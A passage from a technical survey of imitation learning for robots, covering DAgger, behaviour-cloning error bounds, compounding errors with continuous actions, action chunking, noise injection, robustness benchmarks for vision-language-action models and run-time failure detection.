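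In practice, far fewer rounds can be enough. Ross and colleagues trained a linear controller to steer a video-game kart from low-resolution images, on a track that floats in space. When they used only the human's own laps, adding laps didn't help, because the laps were nearly identical and rarely showed a recovery. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

The same problem appeared in Super Mario Bros. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the demonstrations never showed what to do when Mario was pressed up against one, and the cloned policy often got stuck there. DAgger's policies also got stuck in early rounds, but the expert then showed them how to get free.

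DAgger's guarantee does not limit how often the policy crashes during training. In a racing game, a kart that falls off the track reappears in the middle of it, but a real robot may break. Some later variants of DAgger hand control to the expert when the policy seems likely to fail.

### Counting runs instead of steps

For years, the T² bound made plain behaviour cloning look like a poor choice for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that much of the problem disappears when the policy trains on the logarithmic loss, the −log π(u | x) that many engineers already use. If the expert is deterministic and belongs to the class of policies Π that the learner can choose from, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

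J(expert) − J(policy) ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n.

J is the expected total reward, R is the range of possible totals, |Π| is the number of policies in the class and n is the number of demonstrations. The horizon T doesn't appear. So if the robot earns 1 for finishing the task and 0 otherwise, a longer task needs no more demonstrations, as long as the class stays the same size. If it can earn up to 1 at every step, R equals T and the loss grows linearly with T.

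The proof uses d, the share of whole runs in which the policy and the expert disagree at least once. Until the first disagreement they are in the same states, so d is the same whichever of them chooses the actions, and the shift from the expert's states to the learner's no longer matters. A run without a disagreement loses nothing, and any other run loses at most R, so the average loss is at most R·d. Summed over a run, the logarithmic loss is minus the log of the probability that the policy assigns to the expert's whole sequence of actions. Minimising it makes d shrink in proportion to 1/n, with no factor of T.

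This doesn't contradict the older bound. An error rate of 0.001 per step can mean that 10% of 100-step runs contain a mistake, which can produce a loss of 10. If only 0.1% of runs contain a mistake, the loss is at most 0.1, even if the robot never recovers.

To avoid a loss that grows with T², the policy has to use the same network at every step, or at least share most of its weights between steps. With a separate policy for each step, ln|Π| grows with T and the loss again grows with T². If the expert acts randomly and can earn a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T², whatever the algorithm.

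Foster and colleagues also prove that, under the conditions that favour behaviour cloning, no interactive method, including DAgger, can improve on it for every class of policies. They think interaction probably does help in practice, for reasons the theory leaves out, such as networks that can't represent the expert exactly. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, imitators trained on the same number of demonstrations did as well over long runs as over short ones.

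The bound describes how errors scale, but it is hard to use as a certificate. For a class of one million policies and δ = 0.05, it takes about 14,000 demonstrations to guarantee a loss of at most 1% of R, and even a tiny neural network can represent far more than a million policies.

### Errors in a continuous action

Foster and colleagues' result suits tasks with a list of possible actions, such as choosing the next word of a text or the next button to press. When the action is a continuous quantity such as a steering angle, an error of a thousandth of a degree still counts as a disagreement with the expert, so every run contains one and the bound is useless. More data doesn't help, as *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows with an example in which a learner's average error falls in proportion to 1/n but its action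 almost never matches the expert's exactly.

What matters then is how large the deviation becomes. Let x be the robot's distance from the expert's path in metres. At each step the system multiplies the existing deviation by a, and the policy adds a new error of 1 mm:

x' = a·x + 0.001.

| a | Deviation after 20 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.009 m | just under 0.01 m |
| 1 | 0.02 m | 0.1 m |
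| 1.1 | 0.057 m | about 138 m |

With a = 0.9, old errors fade as new ones arrive, so the deviation never reaches 1 cm. With a = 1.1, the deviation grows exponentially, but an engineer who tested the robot for only 20 steps would find it less than 6 cm off course. Test runs therefore need to last as long as the robot's runs in service.

*Incremental stability* is the general form of the case a = 0.9. Take two runs of the same system, with states x and x' and actions u and u'. The system is incrementally stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that, at every step t,

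‖x_t − x'_t‖ ≤ C·ρ^(t−1)·‖x_1 − x'_1‖ + C·Σ ρ^(t−1−k)·‖u_k − u'_k‖,

where the sum covers the earlier steps k = 1 to t − 1. The first term is the effect of starting in different places, and the second is the effect of acting differently. Both fade with time.

A system can be stable in two ways. It is *open-loop stable* if deviations fade when nobody reacts to them, as when a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl. It is *closed-loop stable* under the expert if deviations fade while the expert is steering. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that small imitation errors can be harmful even when a system is stable in both ways.

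They construct a family of problems in which the machine and the expert are smooth, deterministic and stable in both senses. With n demonstrations, some learner can reduce its error on the expert's states to about ε_n. But for any method that learns only from demonstrations and returns a smooth, deterministic policy, the family includes a problem where the method's closed-loop error is at least proportional to 1.05^T · ε_n, up to a fixed cap. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for T = 100 steps and 17,000 for T = 200. The result also covers inverse reinforcement learning and reinforcement learning from logged data, unless they interact further with the machine.

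### Two systems with the same recordings

The proof relies on two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. With one choice of numbers in the construction, each system has a state (p, q) and an action (u, v), and they move as follows:

- System A: p' = 1.2p + 0.3q + u and q' = −0.3p + 0.6q + v
- System B: p' = −0.95p + 0.3q + u and q' = 0.6q + v

In these demonstrations p is always zero, so the expert in both systems applies u = −0.3q and v = 0. This keeps p at zero while q shrinks by 40% at each step. The recordings from A and B are therefore identical. The two experts differ only in how they would respond to a non-zero p, which never occurs in the recordings. The expert would add −1.2p to u in A and 0.95p in B.

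Near zero, a smooth policy is nearly linear, so a learner that copies the demonstrations uses roughly u = kp − 0.3q for some number k. At each step, this policy multiplies p by 1.2 + k in system A and by −0.95 + k in system B. The multipliers differ by 2.15, so for any k at least one of them has an absolute value of at least 1.075. In that system, an error of 1 mm in p grows to about 1.4 m in 100 steps.

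Both systems are open-loop stable, so doing nothing would have been safe. In A, a positive p pushes q down, and the 0.3q term then pulls p back. When the learner copies the expert's −0.3q, it cancels that pull. The expert can cancel it safely because it also corrects p directly, but that correction never appears in the learner's training data.

The full proof introduces the first error in p by starting half the runs in another region, where the expert's action follows a complicated curve. The learner can only approximate this curve, and the approximation error becomes the initial p.

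Simchowitz and colleagues also trained neural networks on a problem of this kind. As training went on, the error on held-out demonstrations fell while the deviation in the closed loop rose. Choosing the version with the lowest held-out error would have meant choosing one of the worst in the closed loop. Random actions stayed closer to the target over time than any of the learned policies. Low error on held-out demonstrations is no evidence that the closed loop is safe, unless something else is known about its stability.

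### Ways around the theorem

The theorem has exceptions, and a smaller example shows how they work. Suppose the system is either x' = 1.1x + u or x' = −1.1x + u, and the learner has no information about which. Any smooth, deterministic policy that depends only on x will make the error grow in at least one of the two systems.

A time-varying policy can alternate between u = −1.1x and u = 1.1x. One of these cancels the error exactly, and before that the error grows by a factor of at most 2.2. A policy with memory can infer the correct sign from the result of its first action. A policy that isn't smooth can divide the distances from zero into bands and switch signs from one band to the next.

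A policy can also choose the sign by tossing a coin at every step. After ten steps, the error remains in only one run in 1,024, but in that run it is 2,656 times its original size. A 95% value at risk would not reflect this failure. The lower bound does not apply to this policy, because its randomness depends on the state, but the rare, large errors would probably make it unacceptable for steering a car.

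Simple policies can avoid exponential error growth in two other cases. In the first, the learner knows the dynamics, so it can consider only policies that stabilise the real machine. In the second, the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path to show how the expert responds to deviations, so ordinary behaviour cloning is enough.

When the machine is not open-loop stable, using a more complex policy doesn't always keep errors small. Simchowitz and colleagues construct problems with many state variables in which the expert keeps the machine stable, but every method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations can have errors that grow like 2^T, up to a cap. This holds even for policies that use memory, randomness and abrupt switching.

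These worst-case results rule out the general argument that if the machine and the expert are both stable, a closely fitted copy of the expert is safe. The results are about systems designed to be difficult, so they don't show that a typical robot arm behaves this way.

### Acting without looking

Many recent robot policies predict a short sequence of actions, called a *chunk*, and execute several of them before observing the scene again. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove that chunking can prevent errors from growing exponentially when the machine is open-loop stable, even though the policy gets less of the feedback that normally corrects errors. Control engineers tend to distrust chunking because of this reduced feedback.

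Suppose a machine halves any deviation x by itself, so x' = 0.5x + u, but the learned policy's action u pushes the wrong way, with u = 0.7x. If the policy reacts at every step, the deviation grows by 20% each time, and 1 cm becomes about 2.5 cm after five steps. Now suppose the policy observes the deviation only once and predicts five actions, each half the size of the one before, because its inaccurate model predicts that the deviation will halve at each step. The first action still raises the deviation to 1.2 cm, but the machine's own stability then outweighs the shrinking actions, and the deviation falls to 0.95, 0.65, 0.41 and finally 0.25 cm.

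In Zhang and colleagues' theorem, the error over the whole run is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, and the constant doesn't depend on T. The chunks must be long enough, but the required length grows only with the logarithm of the system's stability constants. The predicted actions must also come from a policy that would be stable on some model of the machine, although the model can be wrong. Ordinary training doesn't enforce that condition, and they list this among the limitations of their work.

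Robot arms often satisfy the other condition, open-loop stability, because the policy outputs a target position for the gripper and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there. In a simulated task in which an arm hangs up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate. The improvement came mainly from executing the chunks, since a network that predicted a long sequence but executed only the first action did not get the same benefit. The policies observed the full state, so the benefit didn't come from compensating for missing information.

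On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that isn't open-loop stable, chunking made performance much worse. Chunking also has a drawback that these experiments don't measure. Until a chunk ends, the policy can't react to a person who steps into the robot's path, so something else has to detect the person.

### Disturbing the expert

For machines that are not open-loop stable, Zhang and colleagues change the demonstrations instead. A computer adds random noise to each of the expert's actions before the machine executes it, but the recording keeps the action without the noise. The noise pushes the machine off course, so the data include the expert's corrections.

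In the two-system example, noise would make p non-zero. The recordings would then contain a response of either −1.2p or 0.95p, so the learner could identify the system. The recordings don't have to cover every direction, because a policy's errors reach the machine through its actions, just as the noise does. The noise therefore produces the most data in the directions where errors grow fastest.

If the expert keeps the system stable and both are smooth, the total squared error over a run of T steps is at most proportional to T times the squared error on the training data, so the bound grows linearly with T rather than exponentially. The theorem uses equal numbers of clean and noisy demonstrations because noisy ones alone cover the expert's normal path poorly and leave an error that more data may not remove.

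On HalfCheetah, this method performed about as well as DAgger and DART, an earlier method that adjusts the noise to the learner's errors over several rounds. On a simulated humanoid, it was more reliable than either. DAgger sometimes did poorly because its early policies controlled the humanoid so badly that the states they reached were of little use. Recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones severely hurt performance at high noise levels.

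Noise injection needs only one round of data collection, and the robot never runs a half-trained policy. But somebody has to accept that a computer will deliberately disturb a working machine. That may be fine for a robot in a padded laboratory. For a robot doing delicate handwork, Zhang and colleagues say that uniform noise may not be desirable. (The quadrotor experiments with SAFE-GIL also disturbed the expert, but pushed towards obstacles instead of at random.)

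### Training for stability

Another approach is to require the learned policy to be stable. *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning* (Tu, Robey and colleagues, 2021) first shows why low training error isn't enough. In its example, the system doubles any deviation in either of two directions at each step, and the expert cancels the deviation in one step. Almost every run starts with a deviation in the first direction. There is a fair chance that no demonstration starts with one in the second, in which case a policy that doesn't correct deviations in that direction still has zero training error. If a run under this policy starts with such a deviation, the deviation is about a million times larger after 20 steps.

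They therefore restrict training to policies under which the closed loop is incrementally stable, assuming the dynamics are known. The number of demonstrations needed depends on how quickly deviations fade under the expert, which they describe with a number a ≥ 1 (not the multiplier in the earlier table). If deviations shrink by at least a fixed percentage per step, a = 1 and the number of demonstrations doesn't depend on T. The slower deviations fade, the larger a is. In one of their systems, a deviation of 10 shrinks by 27% per step but a deviation of 0.01 by only 0.3%, so small errors fade slowly. For this system, a = 2 and the bound on the number of demonstrations grows with T³.

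One experiment varied the expert's stability in a simulated system with ten state variables, using a setting p that controls how slowly small deviations fade. Each method learned from 250 runs of 100 steps. The table gives the median distance between the learner's final state and the expert's.

| p | Cloning | Cloning with stability penalty | DAgger | DAgger with stability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
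| 1 (most stable) | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 5 (least stable) | 2.07 | 1.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Less stable experts were harder to copy with every method. The stability penalty helped most when the expert was very stable, and at p = 5 it made no clear difference to DAgger.

A penalty encourages stability but, unlike the certificate in Yin and colleagues' method, doesn't prove it. In a linear system, Tu and colleagues found that the constraint made only a small difference, and only when the expert was nearly unstable and data were scarce. For many machines, a policy trained on enough data may turn out to be stable without being forced to be, but the theorem in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* is a reason to check whether it is.

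*Taylor-series imitation learning*, which Daniel Pfrommer and colleagues proposed in 2022, instead requires more information from the expert. The learner matches both the expert's action and the action's derivatives, which describe how the action would change if the state changed slightly. In the two-system example, the derivative with respect to p is −1.2 for one system and 0.95 for the other, so it identifies the system even though p is zero in every recording. A computer can calculate these derivatives if the expert is a program, such as a predictive controller. A human driver can't supply them directly, and Zhang and colleagues consider the requirement exceedingly strong.

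### Copying the wrong cue

A policy can also fit the demonstrations well by relying on something that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it. Researchers call this *causal confusion*. Foster and colleagues cite a 2019 paper on this problem by De Haan and colleagues as an example of the instability of learning from recordings.

Suppose the corridor robot's policy receives its own last correction as an input, along with its offset from the centre line. During the demonstrations, nothing pushes the robot, and the expert removes half the offset at each step, so each correction is half the size of the one before. Two rules predict the expert's next action perfectly: steer towards the centre by half the offset, or ignore the offset and apply half of the last correction.

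The robot now starts in the centre of a corridor where a steady draught pushes it 1 cm to the left at each step. With the first rule, it settles 2 cm from the centre. With the second, it never steers because it has no last correction to repeat, and it reaches the wall after 50 steps.

If noise disturbed the expert's actions, the offset would change without a matching change in the last correction, so only the first rule would still fit the demonstrations. DAgger would also expose the problem, because the expert would see the robot steering straight ahead 30 cm from the centre and say that it should move 15 cm back. A thousand more demonstrations without pushes would not help, because both rules fit all of them.

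Removing the last correction from the inputs would solve the problem here, but it isn't always a good idea. A robot that sees only single camera images may need its history to judge its speed, and memory is one way to avoid exponential error. An engineer who keeps the history can't tell from the recordings alone which rule the network has learned, but could find out by gently pushing the robot a few times during a test run.

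## What can be promised when the world changes?

Theorems about growing imitation errors assume that the learned policy works on the same machine and in the same surroundings as the expert. Outside the laboratory, several things can change:

- **Starting states.** Somebody sets the corridor robot down 0.4 m from the centre, where the expert never was.
- **Appearance.** The building gets a patterned carpet or the camera gets a knock, although the right action in each position stays the same.
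- **Dynamics.** On a mopped floor, the same steering produces a different movement.
- **Tasks or people.** The owner wants the robot to stop at another door, or schoolchildren replace the office workers who used to step aside.

If only the starting state or the carpet changes, the expert's rule is still right, and the policy fails only if it hasn't learned that rule well enough. But the rule itself may be wrong for a new floor or a new task.

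A claim of robustness to distribution shift is meaningful only if we state which changes it covers, because no policy can withstand every change, such as a floor that slides the robot a metre sideways at every step. Engineers call the allowed changes an *uncertainty set*, which they can define by a bound on disturbances, a distance between probability distributions, or a list of test changes.

### A larger bound on the pushes

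The original corridor proof allowed pushes of up to 0.1 m and tolerated a copying error of 0.15 m. If the largest push is W instead, a robot that starts anywhere between the walls ends the next step at most 0.25 + W + ε from the centre. It therefore stays between them if

ε ≤ 0.25 − W.

With pushes of up to 0.2 m, the tolerated error falls to 0.05 m. At 0.25 m the copy has to be perfect, and above that the argument gives no guarantee. A better argument wouldn't help, because even a perfect copy under a steady push w drifts towards an offset of 2w, which is past the wall if w is more than 0.25 m.

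The larger bound also makes the error harder to check. With pushes of 0.2 m, even a perfect copy can approach 0.4 m, which is twice as far out as the recordings go, and the stricter limit on ε must hold there too. The change in the environment has also caused a policy-induced shift.

With the same 5 cm error, the tolerated push would rise to 0.45 m if the policy steered twice as hard as the expert. The policy that copies the expert most closely may therefore not be the safest one if the floor is going to change.

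### Making familiar outcomes more likely

A bound on disturbances treats a push that happens once a year like one that happens every minute. *Distributionally robust optimisation* uses probabilities but doesn't trust them completely. It chooses the policy π that solves

minimise over π: max over Q in 𝒰 of E_Q[L(π)],

where L is the loss and 𝒰 is the set of probability distributions that the engineer allows. If 𝒰 contains only the training distribution, this is ordinary training. The more distributions 𝒰 contains, the more cautious the policy becomes.

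CVaR, the average loss over the worst 1 − α share of outcomes, turns out to be a calculation of this kind. It equals the highest possible mean loss when any outcome may become up to 1/(1−α) times as likely:

CVaR_α(L) = max { E_Q[L] : Q(i) ≤ P(i)/(1−α) for every outcome i }.

To see why, suppose you want to make the mean as high as possible. You would raise the probability of the worst outcome to its cap, then do the same for the next worst, and continue until the probabilities add up to 1. Each cap is 1/(1−α) times the original probability, so the total reaches 1 when you have used the worst 1 − α share of the original distribution. The mean is then the average over that share.

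We can check this with the robot with the scratched walls and broken arms. It loses 0 in 90% of runs, 10 in 6% and 100 in 4%. At α = 0.95 the factor is 20, so the probability of losing 100 can rise from 4% to 80%. The remaining 20% can all go to losing 10, since the factor would allow up to 20 × 6% = 120%. The mean loss is then 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 82, which equals the CVaR found before.

A 95% CVaR of 82 therefore covers a building where the robot breaks its arm in four runs out of five. But it covers only outcomes that already had some probability, since 20 times zero is still zero. If 2% of the original trips were on mopped floors, the 98% CVaR, with its factor of 50, covers a building where the floor is always wet. If none of them were, no choice of α covers that building.

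Over a long run, a small change that lasts can use up almost all of the allowed factor of 20. If a new floor makes every push in a certain 100-step run 3% more likely, the whole run becomes about 19 times as likely (1.03¹⁰⁰).

### Moving outcomes to new places

The *Wasserstein distance* does allow for new outcomes, because it measures how far outcomes have moved. The version relevant here is the smallest root-mean-square displacement over all ways of pairing the outcomes of the old distribution with those of the new one. Adding 5 cm to every push moves the distribution by 5 cm. Adding 50 cm to one push in 100 also moves it by at most 5 cm, since √(0.01 × 0.5²) = 0.05. An uncertainty set with a 5 cm radius therefore includes distributions with pushes that nobody has recorded.

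Someone still has to choose the radius, and *Addressing Behavior Model Inaccuracies for Safe Motion Control in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (Sung, Kim and Hovakimyan, 2024) lets it vary. A simulated car predicts other vehicles' paths with a model of driver behavior. It also estimates how far each driver's actual steering and acceleration differ from the model, and the larger this error has been, the larger the radius. This reduced collisions in simulation. The method is one of the few that address a change in how people behave, but it adjusts only after their behavior has departed from the model.

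### One controller for each kind of shift

Aboudonia and Hovakimyan use separate components for two kinds of distribution shift, following an architecture that Gahlawat and colleagues had proposed. Taylor-series imitation, which matches the expert's derivatives as well as its actions, handles policy-induced shift during training, and an adaptive controller handles environment shift during the flight.

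The adaptive controller predicts the drone's state from a known model, compares the prediction with the measured state, and treats the difference as a disturbance. It smooths this estimate and subtracts it from the command. In the corridor, a crude version would calculate the last push and steer against it at the next step. On the mopped floor, where the robot slides 0.3 m left at each step, it would go to 0.3 m, then 0.15 m, then 0.075 m, and never hit the wall. If the push changed direction at every step, the robot would reach 0.45 m with this correction, compared with 0.3 m without it. The smoothing is meant to keep the controller from reacting to disturbances that change too fast.

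Under certain conditions, adaptive control keeps the distribution of the drone's real states within some Wasserstein distance ρ of what the model predicts. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan then use such a distance in training. The policy has to match the expert under the worst distribution near each recorded state, and since nobody recorded the expert's actions there, the program extrapolates them from the derivatives. A penalty also applies if the next state might break a constraint. For a limit c·z ≤ d on the predicted next state z, the policy avoids the penalty if

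c·z + ‖c‖ · ρ / √(δ/n) ≤ d,

where δ is the permitted probability of a violation and n is the number of limits. With ρ = 2 cm, δ = 5% and two limits, the policy has to keep about 13 cm away from each one.

The method assumes a known linear model, an expert whose derivatives are available, and disturbances that act through the same channels as the controls. The most awkward assumption concerns ρ, which must be set before training even though its value depends on the learned policy. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan chose it empirically. The safety term is a penalty that does not guarantee safety, and it covers only one step ahead from the expert's states. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan leave a joint design of the two components to future work.

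In the simulation, a drone learned from ten demonstrations to fly in a circle of radius 0.8 m. It was not allowed to go beyond 0.8 m in two directions, so the expert's circle touched both limits. Disturbances pushed the plain policy off the circle, and adding the adaptive controller brought it closer again. Both versions entered the forbidden region, as did the plain policy without disturbances. Only the complete method avoided it, by leaving the circle near the limits. The comparison consists of plotted paths, without failure rates. It also adds the robust training and the safety penalty together, so their separate effects can't be determined. The penalty may well account for most of the improvement, because the expert's demonstrations never kept a margin from the limits.

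### Lists of test changes

Nobody has a useful formula for how a kitchen's appearance may change, so VLA researchers mostly test their models on a list of changes. Many start from LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks with 50 demonstrations each. Passing its ordinary test requires little understanding. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved almost imperceptibly. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) mentions a policy that scores 95.1%, although it is thousands of times smaller than a typical VLA model and receives a task number instead of an instruction.

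*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned the 40 tasks into 10,030 variants, each with one kind of change. Some variants move the camera up to twice as far away, for example, or swing it 15° to 75° around the scene. The table gives success rates for models trained only on the ordinary LIBERO demonstrations for the original tasks. The newest model is CogACT2, which Liang, Luo and colleagues introduced in November 2026.

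| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 | CogACT2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary LIBERO) | 97.1% | 94.2% | 96.9% | 99.4% |
| Camera position | 56.4% | 13.8% | 78.4% | 91.1% |
| Robot's starting pose | 31.9% | 6.0% | 73.6% | 93.0% |
| Object layout | 74.2% | 68.9% | 84.5% | 90.2% |
| Wording of the instruction | 79.5% | 58.8% | 80.8% | 95.5% |
| Lighting | 88.7% | 85.0% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
| Background | 93.3% | 81.4% | 94.1% | 99.4% |
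| Image noise | 75.8% | 79.0% | 89.0% | 95.9% |
| All variants | 69.6% | 53.6% | 84.4% | 94.6% |

This is a large improvement in about a year, though not every recent model shares it. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) loses only 1.6 percentage points when the lighting changes, but succeeds in only 9.8% of variants with a moved camera.

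A model can also score well on a robustness test for a bad reason. Fei and colleagues wondered why rewording the instruction hurt OpenVLA-OFT so little, so they deleted the instruction. On one group of tasks, success hardly changed. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, because the robot still tended to carry out the original task. Rewording had done little harm because the model was ignoring the instruction. Similarly, when Zhou and colleagues removed the target object from the scene, the arm still reached for the place where the object usually stood and closed its gripper.

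*LIBERO-PRO* tests these weaknesses by moving objects further and by changing the task within a familiar scene. CogACT2 leads Liang and colleagues' comparison, with 98.9% success on reworded instructions and 87.7% on objects that look different, but it succeeds in only 32.7% of episodes with moved objects and 33.5% with a new task. The same model scored 90.2% on "object layout" in LIBERO-Plus, where some variants only add clutter. Anyone who claims that a policy is robust to layout changes needs to specify which changes and how large they are.

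Neither list includes changed dynamics. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) included them, along with sensor faults, in *LIBERO-MOR*, which has 22 changes in total at three strengths. Seven policies that succeeded in 79 to 97% of ordinary episodes succeeded in 40 to 63% of the altered ones. Delayed commands alone cut success by about half. Averaging over strengths can hide a sharp drop. For example, π0.5 kept 67% of its ordinary success rate with mild motion blur, 36% with medium blur and 0.5% with strong blur.

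Real changes also occur together. Sawada and Kasahara tested 400 starting situations with six changes, first one at a time and then all at once. The prediction that a policy survives the combination exactly when it survives each change separately was wrong for up to 34.5% of the situations. Errors went both ways and partly cancelled, so the overall success rate could look predictable when the individual outcomes weren't. When mild changes were combined, three quarters of one policy's failures happened in situations where it had passed all six separate tests.

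A benchmark score is an average over the test variants its designers chose, and none of these benchmarks includes a person in the scene. CogACT2's 94.6% means it failed on about 540 variants. The score doesn't distinguish a robot that stops short of the can from one that knocks it off the table.

### Does broader training data solve the problem?

Broader training data is meant to make new situations familiar. Liang and colleagues pretrained CogACT2 on about 9,800 hours of robot demonstrations, plus human videos and motion targets computed from still images. They then trained it on tidy scenes from RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, and tested it in scenes with random clutter, lighting and table heights. Pretraining raised the success rate in these randomised scenes by 35 percentage points, to 74.0%, but by only 3.5 points in tidy scenes. When they also trained on randomised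 scenes, the success rate there rose to 94.8%.

Targeted data can work too. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 runs from varied scenes, and its success rate with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with changed starting poses it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) reached 96.2% on changed starting poses with the ordinary demonstrations and no large-scale robot pretraining, by changing how training weights different errors. Some weaknesses evidently come more from the training method than from a shortage of data. The *ΔWAM* model did much worse with moved cameras (60.9%) and new layouts (58.4%).

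CogACT2 still scores low on moved objects and new tasks after all its pretraining, which is the best evidence against relying on data alone. Its results on a real robot are also less encouraging than those in simulation. In a pick-and-place task, it succeeded in 93.3% of trials with familiar objects and 60.0% with unfamiliar objects and tablecloths. Without pretraining, the figures were 66.7% and 46.7%. Pretraining therefore helped in both settings but widened the gap between them from 20.0 to 33.3 percentage points.

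For new tasks, a different kind of training may matter more. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used trial and error, without demonstrations, to train a model that reasons in words before each movement. It succeeds in only 74.4% of ordinary LIBERO episodes, but in 57.4% of episodes with a new task in a familiar scene. They report a success rate of 0.75% for π0.5 on such tasks, while Liang and colleagues report 25.3%, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. It is also hard to attribute the advantage to the training method alone, because the new model is about eight times as large as π0.5.

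Changes can also combine in too many ways for any dataset to contain them all. Seven kinds of change with ten settings each make ten million combinations. Networks don't need to be trained on every combination, but Sawada and Kasahara's results suggest that networks don't reliably handle the ones missing from their training data.

More demonstrations help only if the expert can cope with the change. The corridor expert would collide every time on the mopped floor, so recording more of its runs there wouldn't show the robot how to avoid a collision. The robot needs an expert who steers harder when the floor is wet, and a way to detect when it is wet.

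## Can a policy be stopped before it fails?

A policy that can't cope with a wet floor could still be safe if something stopped the robot in time. *Run-time failure detection* is meant to do that. At each step, a program computes a score for how unfamiliar the situation is, or how uncertain the policy is. If the score exceeds a threshold, the robot stops, asks a question or hands control to a person. A safety filter needs a stated constraint and usually a model of the machine, but a failure detector can work without either.

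In the corridor, the score could be the robot's distance from the centre line. The nine recorded runs in the conformal prediction example gave a limit of 26 cm, and a normal run has at most a 20% chance of exceeding it. On the mopped floor, the robot slides 30 cm in its first step, so the alarm sounds while it is still 20 cm from the wall. But like a safety filter, the monitor may miss the danger if it shares a faulty camera with the policy.

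### Measuring unfamiliarity and doubt

Robots with cameras need a score that works on images. Most detectors use *features*, the lists of numbers into which the policy's own network converts what the camera sees. Lyu, Chen and Beksi (2026), in *SentryVLA*, pause a robot when its features are too far from those of normal runs. They measure this with the Mahalanobis distance,

√( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) ),

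where z is the current list of features, μ is the average over normal runs and Σ describes how the features vary in those runs. A deviation of 0.5 counts as 5 in a feature that normally varies by 0.1, but only as 0.5 in one that varies by 1.

*Random network distillation* uses two networks to measure how unfamiliar an input is. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to reproduce the first's outputs on inputs from successful runs. The second network's error is the unfamiliarity score, because this error tends to be large on inputs unlike the training data.

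Other scores measure disagreement among several actions sampled from the policy. The variance of the actions can mislead, because it can be high when a policy passes an obstacle equally often on the left and the right, even though both routes may work reliably. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, therefore sort the samples into bins and compute their entropy. Eight samples split evenly between two bins have an entropy of ln 2 = 0.69, however far apart the bins are, while eight samples in eight different bins have an entropy of ln 8 = 2.08.

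A detector can also learn from failures. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small classifier to predict from a VLA model's internal features whether a run will fail. The classifier needs recordings of both failed and successful runs, but it adds less than a millisecond per decision. By comparison, sampling ten actions instead of one makes the VLA model π0 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower.

Many detectors use conformal prediction on successful runs to set their alarm threshold. The threshold often varies with time, as in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) and *FailureSpot* (2026), because scores rise and fall even when a task goes well. If a new successful run comes from the same source as the calibration runs, the chance that it triggers a false alarm at any point is at most the rate the engineer chose. The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures. An alarm that sounded at random in 5%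 of runs would satisfy a 5% limit on false alarms but catch only 5% of failures.

### How many failures they catch

*SAFE* compares these kinds of score on simulated tasks left out of the detectors' training data. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a random failed run gets a higher score than a random successful one. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

| Kind of score | Best version | AUC on unseen tasks |
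|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen action | Least likely part of the action | 61.6% |
| Disagreement among ten sampled actions | Variation in the gripper command | 70.8% |
| Change from one plan to the next | One sample per step | 73.7% |
| Distance between features | Nearest recorded examples | 73.9% |
| Classifier on internal features | SAFE, simpler network | 78.0% |

The averages cover slightly different sets of VLA models, because some scores don't apply to every model. The classifier's lead may also be partly due to run length. Its simpler version adds up its outputs over time, and Römer and colleagues found that accumulated scores identify failed runs mainly because those runs last longer. However, a second version of SAFE doesn't add up its outputs and still reached 77.0%.

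Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, tested FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful runs. Its best score comes from a network that learns to turn the features of successful runs into standard random noise. New features that produce unusually large noise values are probably unfamiliar. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, was about 76% on four simulated tasks and 74% on a real robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. These figures slightly overstate the accuracy to expect in practice, because they average the best score in each case and an engineer couldn't know in advance which that would be.

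Römer and colleagues' method raises an alarm only when both the observations are unfamiliar and the sampled actions have high entropy. They tested it on five tasks, including folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. They also tried an alarm that needs only one of the two signals. Alarm times in the table are fractions of the maximum run length.

| Alarm rule and threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Average alarm time |
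|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals, separate threshold at each step | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Both signals, conformal band | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Both signals, constant conformal threshold | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Either signal, constant conformal threshold | 93% | 57% | 0.20 |
| Either signal, separate threshold at each step | 100% | 95% | 0.02 |

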